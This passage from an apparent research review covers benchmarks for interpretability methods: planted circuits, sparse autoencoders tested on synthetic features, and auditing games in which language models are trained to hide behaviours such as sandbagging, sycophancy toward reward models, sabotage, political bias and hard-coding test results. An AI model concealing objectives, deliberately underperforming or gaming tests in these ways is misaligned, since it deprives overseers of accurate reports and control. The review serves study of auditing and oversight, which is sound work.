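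Most of the difference comes from patching each connection in turn, which had the worst score of the ten methods on the planted network and the best on GPT-2 small. Without it, the correlation for GPT-2 small rises to about 0.35. These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten methods, some of them close variants of each other, one planted network, and two different kinds of score.

Rankings at the top and bottom carried over from the planted network to the language models better than those in the middle. The method with the best recovery score, a version of EAP with integrated gradients, also had the best or nearly the best behavioural score on this task in all four language models. The basic gradient method for whole components did worse than random on the planted network and also did poorly in the language models. Someone choosing a method could reasonably use planted networks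 to make a shortlist, but small differences between the shortlisted methods may not carry over.

Rankings may not even carry over between planted networks. On InterpBench, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did best, and the gradient-based EAP did badly. On the planted network of Mueller and colleagues, EAP did far better than patching each connection in turn. The two intervention methods differ because ACDC removes connections as it goes and so tests later ones in a reduced network. Still, it would be risky to conclude from either benchmark that interventions find circuits better than gradients do, or the reverse.

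More recent work uses models that are meant to be closer to real language models but have no particular algorithm planted in them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a natural-language model built so that exactly K neurons fire in each pass through a feed-forward module, which makes the module's output a sum of K known vectors. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find this kind of decomposition, so researchers can compare what a method finds with the neurons that actually fired. The paper argues that such a model is needed because earlier ground truth came from toy models with hand-made tasks, and it is unclear how those findings transfer.

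The ground truth here is a list of the active neurons and what each one adds to the output. There is no written program for the whole model, because training still determines what the neurons respond to and how they work together. *Sparse Transformer* reports small circuits that reproduce individual predictions, but researchers had to find these circuits in the trained model, whereas they know a compiled program's circuits in advance.

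## Sparse autoencoders tested on planted features

Circuit benchmarks such as InterpBench have too few features for testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so researchers who want to test SAEs against known features usually generate artificial activations instead of taking them from a network. They make up a list of features, add some of them together to produce each activation, and check whether an SAE trained on these activations recovers the features.

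### Superposition

These tests assume that real networks also build their activations by adding up features. Elhage and colleagues explored this idea in 2022 with toy models small enough to plot. They gave a network a list of made-up features, most of them zero on any one input. The network had to compress the list into a layer with fewer dimensions than features and then reconstruct it. Superposition appeared when features were rarely active, and the overlapping directions formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs and polygons.

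Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two dimensions. Feature 1 has one dimension to itself, while features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the other:

activation = (x₁, x₂ − x₃).

If only feature 3 is active, at 0.8, the activation is (0, −0.8), and anyone who knows the directions can identify the feature and its value. If the features are active at 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE that has learned the right directions outputs feature 1 at 0.5, feature 2 at 0.2 and feature 3 at zero. Two of the three values are wrong, but the features still add up to (0.5, 0.2), so the reconstruction is perfect. No method could distinguish the true values from the wrong ones using this activation alone, because both sets produce it.

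Cui and colleagues prove that the SAEs they analyse recover the features exactly if the features are so rare that two are almost never active together. They also show that, in general, SAEs shrink or lose some features.

### How an SAE is trained

An SAE's encoder chooses how much of each direction in its dictionary to use for an activation x (usually none), and its decoder adds up the directions in those amounts, z₁ to zₘ, to get a reconstruction x̂. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a latent, to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the features of the network. The traditional training loss is

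loss = average over activations of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|) ].

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity. With λ = 0.1, a perfect reconstruction whose z's add up to 6 has a loss of 0.6. A reconstruction with a squared error of 0.2 and z's adding up to 3 has a loss of 0.5, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the less accurate reconstruction.

Newer designs control the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps the k largest for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, so the number can vary between inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the activation from a small group of latents alone, then from successively larger groups that each include the previous one. This encourages it to put general concepts in the smallest group.

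The loss doesn't measure how well an SAE recovers the network's real features, because nobody knows what they are or how many there are. Comparing SAEs doesn't identify them either. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites earlier work that found only about 30% of features in common between SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

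Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, which gives 32 features per dimension. Earlier tests of this kind typically used about two, whereas SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 features at varying strengths. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so both settings matched the planted data.

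The experimenters measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each planted feature and the latent with the most similar direction (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones).

When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the features were recoverable. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

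They then made some features far more common than others, as seems to happen in language models. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

The uneven frequencies explain much of this. With the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity and the rarest half for less than 1%, so an SAE can miss that half and lose almost no explained variance. That explanation doesn't apply when all features are equally common. In that case the SAEs must have built their reconstructions from directions other than the planted ones, which is possible because 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions can combine in a huge number of ways to approximate any given activation.

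### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE scores on real activations when they prevent part of it from learning. They had noticed that a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training and 86% by the end, though most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points. SAEs may therefore score well without finding new directions.

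They trained three restricted sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at random values. The second could change its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The third had a frozen encoder, which set at random what each latent responds to, so it could learn only each latent's threshold and decoder direction.

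To score interpretability, the experimenters gave a language model up to 15 texts that strongly activated a latent and had it describe the latent. A second model used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the latent, and its accuracy was the score. For probing, the experimenters picked the single latent that best separated texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment. For causal editing, they swapped latent values to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

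| BatchTopK SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline scores, including the 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, come from whichever restricted version did best on each measure, and no single version achieves both the 0.69 for probing and the 0.73 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. Over three layers in two language models, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

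Freezing the directions in the restricted versions still lets the encoder learn what each latent responds to, and some tests measure only that. Chanin showed this by shuffling the directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent had another latent's direction. The SAE's probing score stayed at 0.86 and its interpretability score at 0.79, but its editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. An SAE with random directions and a trained encoder should therefore do well at probing.

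Chanin also tested a completely untrained SAE, with a random encoder and decoder. It did clearly worse than the trained SAE on all three measures, scoring 0.74 for probing, 0.69 for interpretability and 0.29 for editing. But its probing score is about two-thirds of the way from guessing to the trained SAE's 0.86, which leaves little room to distinguish a good SAE from a mediocre one.

The version with nearly fixed directions did well even at editing, which does depend on them. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of closely matching any given feature. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a real feature, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in this model. A partial match may be enough for editing. Raising the required similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95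 only lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, although even 0.95 allows a similarity of 0.3 with a real feature.

The frozen baselines are therefore better evidence against the scores than against SAEs themselves. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the same three baselines alongside it and report the gap in scores on each measure.

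### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants features with more of the structure that researchers expect in language. Its standard model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Of all the features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when its parent, "dog", is active and its siblings are not. These names are only for illustration, since the planted features are random directions without meanings. Some features also tend to occur together, and a few are hundreds of times more common than the rarest.

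The benchmark gives two separate scores. The first is the average similarity in direction between latents and the planted features they are paired with. The second, F1, measures how closely each latent's activity matches its feature's presence. It combines the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present with the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent is active, and equals 1 when both shares are 100%.

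Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, explained the most variance but did badly on both recovery scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained even more of the variance but recovered the features less well, so the reconstruction score alone would have wrongly suggested an improvement. These SAEs had apparently learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features.

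To estimate the best score an SAE could reach, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the true labels to train a simple classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features. The classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contain the information that the SAEs miss. Some gap is expected because SAEs have to work without labels.

In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on the same benchmark. TopK again recovered the features best, but Matryoshka came last, the opposite of its result in the original paper. The two groups used different training settings and slightly different recovery scores, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified the Matryoshka loss to reduce how many latents almost never activate. So even when the true features are known, a ranking of designs may reflect how well each was tuned rather than the designs themselves.

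### Testing the proxy measures

Researchers can also use planted features to check the measures used to evaluate SAEs. Chanin audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests for language models. Two of them involve removing latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. The evaluator removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and checks whether probes for other professions still work.

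Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP for the planted features. A good measure should rank the 35 SAEs in roughly the same order as their true quality. In the table, true quality means how closely an SAE's directions match the planted ones. Interpretability and causal editing can't be checked this way because they need real text or a real language model.

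The other two columns come from Gemma-2-2B. For the training column, Chanin scored four SAEs repeatedly as they trained. For the seeds column, he ran each test five times on one finished SAE, changing only the random seed, and divided the standard deviation of the scores by their average.

| Measure | Rank correlation with true quality | As training proceeds | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
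| Sparse probing | +0.49 to +0.87 | Rises | 0.3–1.2% |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | +0.65 | Falls for two SAEs of four | 4.4% |
| SCR, removing 500 latents | −0.64 | Falls | 6.2% |
| TPP, removing 10 latents | −0.03 | Rises | 39% |
| TPP, removing 500 latents | +0.60 | Falls | 2.8% |
| Automated interpretability | Not testable | Rises | 0.5% |
| Causal editing | Not testable | Rises | 0.2% |

Sparse probing tracked the SAEs' true quality best. TPP at its standard setting of 10 latents was uncorrelated with true quality. At 500 latents it looks better, but it correlated even more strongly (+0.71) when Chanin ran it on rare planted features that the SAEs weren't expected to learn, so it is probably measuring something else. SCR seems acceptable at 10 latents, but at 500 it tends to rank better SAEs below worse ones. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the planted features themselves, and the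 standard version of SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained ones. He recommends abandoning both SCR and TPP.

The training column is weaker evidence than the results on planted features. Chanin treats a score that falls during training as a sign of a bad measure, which is reasonable if training improves an SAE. But training directly improves only the loss, and the tests on planted features showed that reconstruction can improve while recovery gets worse. On Gemma-2-2B, nobody can check whether the features improved or worsened when SCR fell.

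Sparse probing doesn't use an SAE's directions, so it can't detect when they are random, and an SAE with random directions gets nearly the same score. Its scores still track the ground truth well across the 35 SAEs, probably because these were all trained normally and the ones with better encoders tended to have better directions too.

Chanin used the variation between seeds to calculate how far apart two SAEs must score in single runs for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. The threshold is 0.008 for a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, and 0.083 for TPP with 50 latents. When he scored interpretability on 200 latents, as Korznikov and colleagues did, the threshold was about 0.04. Their gap of 0.03 between trained and restricted SAEs could therefore be noise, so it shows neither that the two are equal nor that training helps.

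Retraining adds more noise to the scores. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs from three random starts each. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the four variants more clearly than chance would, and 4 of those 7 measured basic properties such as reconstruction. The other 27 may be better than this result suggests, because the four variants might be equally good. But much published progress on SAEs consists of comparisons between designs that differ this little.

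### What failure and success imply

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test, arguing that an SAE design that fails even when its assumption holds has little chance of working on a real language model. The assumption is that activations are sums of a few fixed directions, which is true by construction in the planted data but at best approximately true in a real network.

SAEs failed even on planted features that were straight directions. People often explain SAEs' disappointing results on language models by suggesting that real features may not be straight directions. That may be true, but it can't explain the failures on these planted features.

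The argument holds for real models only if the planted data is also no harder than real activations in any other way. That is doubtful for the test with 100 dimensions, because its features may be more crowded than real ones. One measure of crowding is the average similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour. It is about 0.15 for SynthSAEBench, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce the same value in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. It is about 0.36 for 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions. TopK still worked at that level of crowding when all features were equally common, so recovery isn't impossible, but the designs that failed might have done better if the features had been less crowded.

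Passing the test is much weaker evidence. Suppose 90% of the methods that work on real models pass a planted test, and so do 50% of those that don't. A failure multiplies the odds that a method doesn't work by 5, while a pass multiplies the odds that it does by only 1.8. If the planted data are harder than real activations, so that only 60% of the good methods pass, a failure multiplies the odds by just 1.25 and a pass by 1.2. (All these percentages are invented.)

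TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in one artificial world but 43% in another that differed only in how common each feature was, so passing one planted-feature test doesn't guarantee passing a similar one. Korznikov and colleagues add that restricted versions of TopK also score close to the trained version on real activations, and conclude that its success was an artefact of the simple setup. That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They had argued that these scores can't show whether an SAE has found the right features, in which case the scores also can't show that TopK failed to find them.

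Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have evidence that their benchmark resembles real language models. It reproduces several patterns known from those models, including the strong results of Matryoshka SAEs on SAEBench and the gap between SAEs and classifiers trained with labels. This is reassuring, although SAEBench includes the SCR and TPP metrics, which Chanin later found unreliable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features to plant or how crowded and correlated to make them, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought of.

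Those choices can affect the audit's result. When Chanin repeated it in three variants of the artificial world, the correlation between SCR and true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. He trained only five SAEs in each variant, so the exact figures are imprecise, but a measure that looks valid in one plausible world may not be valid in another.

### Replies in defence of SAEs

One reply is that features may be spread over groups of latents, so we shouldn't look for a single latent that matches each feature. Korznikov and colleagues answer that people label and steer latents one at a time, which makes sense only if single latents mean something. They also repeated the probing test with five latents and found that the best restricted versions came within 3 to 8% of the trained SAEs, which they count as evidence against the reply. However, in five of their six comparisons the trained SAE's lead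 was larger with five latents than with one, as we would expect if groups of latents carried some of the information.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately used only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, because they think every SAE for a language model also has too few latents. When a dictionary is too small, training favors mixing several features in one latent, and they want designs that resist this. The mismatch may also seem unfair, but the test with 3,200 latents and 3,200 features doesn't have it.

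The most promising defence of SAEs is that the failures are real but due to current designs. Both groups allow for this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take their results as a reason to keep working on new designs, and Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that many features share. TopK's 99.9% shows that an SAE can recover thousands of overlapping features, at least under simple conditions. The defence can also be tested. If a later design recovered nearly all the features in SynthSAEBench but still did worse than simple baselines on practical tasks, as current SAEs often do, it would be much harder to blame the design. The obvious assumption to question would then be that real features are straight directions.

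## Language models trained to hide a known behaviour

Tests with planted features show whether a method can recover directions in artificial activations, but people who check a language model before its release usually want to know whether it does anything its developers don't want and don't know about. To test methods for finding such behaviour, researchers play an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and another team, which doesn't know what it is, has to find it. Researchers call the trained model a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of people.

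The planted behaviour gives the game a known right answer, just as LIGO's organisers had one when they secretly added fake signals to the analysts' data. The answer covers what the model does but not which heads or features produce it.

Marks and colleagues introduced these auditing games in 2025. They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four detected it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) says that teams identified the objective by inspecting the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) found active in the model.

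Less access may make the game much harder. In another game that year, Taylor and colleagues trained some models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests. Auditors who could only exchange text with the models couldn't identify which ones were sandbagging. But the two games used different models and behaviours, so comparing them can't show how much access mattered.

A game with human teams is also hard to repeat, because the teams can't search again for a behaviour they already know about. Researchers have therefore started using language models as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one such agent found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models.

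### 56 models and 14 behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to run the auditing game many times under controlled conditions. They made versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

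Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from conversations that demonstrate it, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. The resulting models often described their own behaviour when asked, which would have made it too easy to find, so they were then trained not to. The milder training had the model imitate answers with the confession edited out, while the stronger training, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting and two ways of concealing them gave 56 models.

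The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In each run, it could chat with the target and use one extra tool, and then it listed ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was correct. This rule is generous because an auditor that lists common faults, such as flattery, will sometimes be right without having found anything. Each combination of model and tool was run 16 times.

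With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools did not use the target's internals. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts that took the target out of its usual role. Depending on the tool, the target had to continue plain text instead of answering in a chat (58.0% success), write the user's next message (53.2%), or continue an answer whose first words the helper had chosen (51.6%). When the auditor had to write such prompts itself, success fell to about 35%.

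White-box tools read or change the model's activations. Their value depended on how the target had been trained:

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Less than one point |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse than chat alone |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse than chat alone |

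Researchers who built only the first kind of model would have concluded that white-box tools help. How a model was trained also affected success more than the choice between most tools. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the first kind of model and 22.2% on the last. On the last kind, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

A white-box tool can clearly help an auditor and still do worse than the alternatives. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever someone raised specific legislation. The auditor identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two prompting tools.

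A low score may also be the auditor's fault. When the target was a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results, the SAE showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles. It never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled the auditor. Steering the target's activations towards honesty cut success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often claimed faults they didn't have and the auditor pursued them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Their scores therefore measure how well a particular auditor does with each tool, and the tools might rank differently with a better auditor.

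Sheshadri and colleagues know what they trained into Llama, but they don't have a complete list of what it does. Llama had quirks before they trained it further, and they didn't remove these. They acknowledge that an auditor might find one of these quirks instead of the planted one, which complicates scoring. An auditor that reports ten real faults but misses the planted one scores zero.

Measuring false alarms requires models with nothing to find, so it is hard for the same reason. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two benign ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but an audit that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The sabotaging models were also not trained to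 hide their behaviour, so the result applies only to overt sabotage.

### The elicitation confounder

Suppose an auditor finds the hidden behaviour in 40% of models without a tool and 60% with one. If the auditor would also have reached 60% by asking the model "why did you do that?", the improvement doesn't show that the tool revealed anything about the model's internals. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and build a benchmark that controls how much a model's own explanation reveals.

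Each Pando model answers yes or no to one kind of question, such as whether to buy a car. The input lists ten fields, including brand, condition, horsepower and price, and the answer follows a randomly chosen decision tree of depth 1 to 4. A tree of depth 2 uses two fields. For example, it might accept a new car only if it has more than 300 horsepower, and a used one only if it has fewer than 250.

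Zhong and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples for each tree, and kept only models that followed the tree at least 95% of the time. They varied what the models learned to output after the answer:

- With true explanations, the model gives the fields and thresholds that decided the case.
- With false explanations, the answer is still correct, but the reason comes from a different tree that shares no fields with the real one.
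- With no explanations, the model learns only to answer yes or no.

They trained 20 models for each combination of three kinds of question, four depths and three kinds of explanation, which makes 720.

For every method, GPT-5.1 then received the same ten inputs with the trained model's answers, plus the output of one tool at a time, and wrote a rule for predicting the answers. GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 new inputs, and the score was how often it predicted the trained model's answer correctly.

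An information bound makes the confounder precise. Let D be the ten examples, V the explanation the model gives when asked, W the tool's output, X a new input, and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that sees X and whatever stands in the brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) ).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the model's answer for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. A tool can therefore raise the best achievable accuracy only by adding information that questioning the model didn't provide. If it adds 0.005 nats (the natural unit of information), accuracy can rise by at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. If a true explanation gives the whole rule, the explanation and the input determine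 the answer, so the tool adds no information and can't improve accuracy.

The proof takes two steps. The best predictor always picks the more likely answer, so W can't improve its accuracy by more than the average amount by which W changes the probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then bounds that average change in terms of the amount of information.

Zhong and colleagues infer that any improvement from a tool must come from information beyond the examples and the explanation. This inference holds for the best possible predictor, but GPT-5.1 isn't one. They also tested a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and took a vote among them. On models without explanations, it reached 77.1%, while GPT-5.1 reached 75.0% from the same examples. GPT-5.1 therefore left some information unused, and a tool could have raised its score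 just by drawing attention to that information.

### What each tool added

The table gives the average share of new answers that each method predicted correctly. Every method except the tree search adds one thing to the ten examples.

| Method | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
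| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Tree search on the ten examples | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Asking the model worked better than any tool when the explanations were true. When they were false, asking worked slightly worse than ignoring the explanations, so the training had the effect Zhong and colleagues intended.

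When explanations were absent or false, the two gradient-based methods raised GPT-5.1's score by roughly 3 to 5 points compared with the examples alone. Plain gradients score the words of the input as a gradient saliency map scores pixels, and RelP (relevance patching) uses a modified version of the same calculation. The other tools' effects ranged from lowering the score by 1.7 points to raising it by 0.5. These tools included the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of the network into predicted words, and circuit tracing, which follows influences between features through the layers.

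The tree search used no information from inside the model, yet it did about as well as plain gradients. It relied on knowledge that the rule was a tree, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't have. Still, the comparison suggests that plain gradients improved accuracy no more than a more thorough analysis of the ten examples did. There is better evidence that RelP revealed something about the model. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well each written rule named the right fields and no others. On models without explanations, the score was 78.4% with RelP, 68.0% with the tree search and 61.6% with the examples alone.

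RelP's lead was smaller on accuracy because knowing which fields a rule uses is only part of knowing the rule. A tree of depth 4 uses four fields but has 15 separate splits, and ten examples are too few to determine them all. At that depth, RelP raised the score for naming fields from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. RelP helped accuracy more when there were fewer examples, leading by about 10 points with three examples instead of ten.

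Zhong and colleagues then looked at why the other tools failed. For 80 of the car models, they analysed what explained the variation in the importance scores each tool gave to the two-valued fields. Whether a field belonged to the planted rule explained an additional 55.5% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19.0% for plain gradients, but at most 2.3% for the other tools they analysed. For the logit lens, 46.8% of the variation depended on which field was being scored. So the logit lens may have given brand a higher score than drivetrain whether or not the model used either one. These tools mostly showed what the input was about, though the information about the decision might still be in the activations.

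They also had Claude Code, an AI programming agent, try to build a better method. After 78 experiments over about 25 hours, its best method beat RelP's accuracy by only one or two points.

### How the planting affects the search

Zhong and colleagues admit that their planted trees are artificial, but argue that the failures are still informative, because if most tools can't find a simple rule over ten labelled fields, real auditing should be harder still. Like the case for InterpBench's planted circuits, this reasoning depends on the artificial case being easier in every way that matters.

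There is good evidence that planting a behaviour can make it too easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. The training shifted the activations even on unrelated text. Adding an amplified version of the average shift to the model's activations often made it write about what it had been taught. A model that acquired an unwanted behaviour gradually, over months of varied training, might have no such trace, and an auditor would often have no earlier version to compare it with.

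Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the traces depend on the training method. They trained three harmless quirks into two small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a fixation on submarines in military contexts. For each quirk they used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that the models showed it about equally often, mostly within six percentage points. Without this adjustment, a quirk might be easier to find just because the model showed it more.

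The models still differed widely in how easily the tools exposed the quirk, and the ranking of the training methods on this measure changed from one quirk to another. Retraining with the examples in a different order made little difference, so chance in training doesn't seem to explain the variation, though this was tested on only one quirk. Taking the training examples from a different source changed how easily the tools exposed the quirk, even when the quirk and the training method stayed the same.

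Szablewski and colleagues used one method that came closer to how a model might acquire a habit in practice. OLMo, one of the two models, has public training data, so they altered part of the data for one of its original training stages. The model then learned the quirk along with everything else that stage teaches. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret. Another method, training a fresh model of the other type on answers from a model that already had the quirk, hid it just as well with far fewer resources. Using one of their tools, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), an auditor identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned from them.

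Mixing unrelated examples into the training data is a standard remedy, and Minder and colleagues had found that it weakened the traces. Szablewski and colleagues could not confirm this effect. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, they found that an equal share of unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two cases and easier in two, with no real change in the other four.

All this suggests that planted quirks make interpretability tools look better than they are, but planting can also make the tools perform worse. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando car models and found side effects that Zhong and colleagues had not measured. The models scored only 85.7% as high as the original model on chat quality, and a judge could easily distinguish their written reasoning from the original's. Wang, Bau and Wallace then trained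 the same rules into fresh copies using DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and this undid much of the damage. The logit lens's results tended to improve more in models that regained more general ability.

The logit lens's failure on Pando may therefore reflect damage to the models as well as the limits of the logit lens. But Wang, Bau and Wallace got mixed results when they also planted biases in a model that answers medical questions. A similar tool detected more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality. These are correlations, as they acknowledge, and nobody can yet use them to predict whether a more realistic model will be easier or harder to audit.

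When a tool fails on one model with a planted behaviour and works on another, the difference could come from how the models were built. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models built in many different ways and giving little weight to any single model. This would show which results hold across these methods, but not whether behaviours that nobody planted resemble those produced by any of them.

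### Taking the answer from an unmodified model

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, start from odd things that ordinary models already do, rather than planting a behaviour, and find out what changes them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum, whose two parameters were named max and min. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first, rounds down, and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts, the model wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9. When the experimenters renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

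The experimenters first collect 30 responses from the model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collects new responses each time to see how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, a judge checks how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

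The right answers come from the edits rather than the explanation, which may be partly wrong or incomplete. A claim such as "renaming the parameters would change this behaviour" counts as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Results in between are left out. The false claims are plausible, since each describes an edit that the investigating model thought worth trying.

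Tools can also be scored on behaviour that nobody trained into the model. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and judged how likely a claim was to be true. In other runs it could also use one of three tools that describe activations: an activation oracle, an SAE, or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a free-form description of an activation. The predictor without a tool had read the same conversation, so a tool got no credit for what the text already made clear.

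None of the three tools improved the predictions for either of the two models tested. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same result, as did an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings. The tools changed the predictor's answers, but the cases where they made the answers worse offset the cases where they helped.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to hint at a secret word without using it. They mixed 90% ordinary chat into the training data to make traces of the secret less obvious. An activation oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

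Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a planted secret shows up in the activations as something foreign, such as the idea of a tree in a conversation that never mentions trees. An auditor can succeed by looking for whatever doesn't belong. In the randomNum case, the cause and the effect are both already in the text, and the predictor needs the link between them. The tools' descriptions nearly always mentioned the feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. Only 0.6% of the natural-language autoencoder's true claims stated that one thing caused the other.

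That explanation fits the results, though other differences could contribute. The predictors could only read activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues excluded steering and patching because a predictor that could intervene might come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also excluded gradients, the only type of method that reliably helped on Pando. Their result is therefore evidence against tools that describe activations, but methods that trace how the answer was computed might do better.

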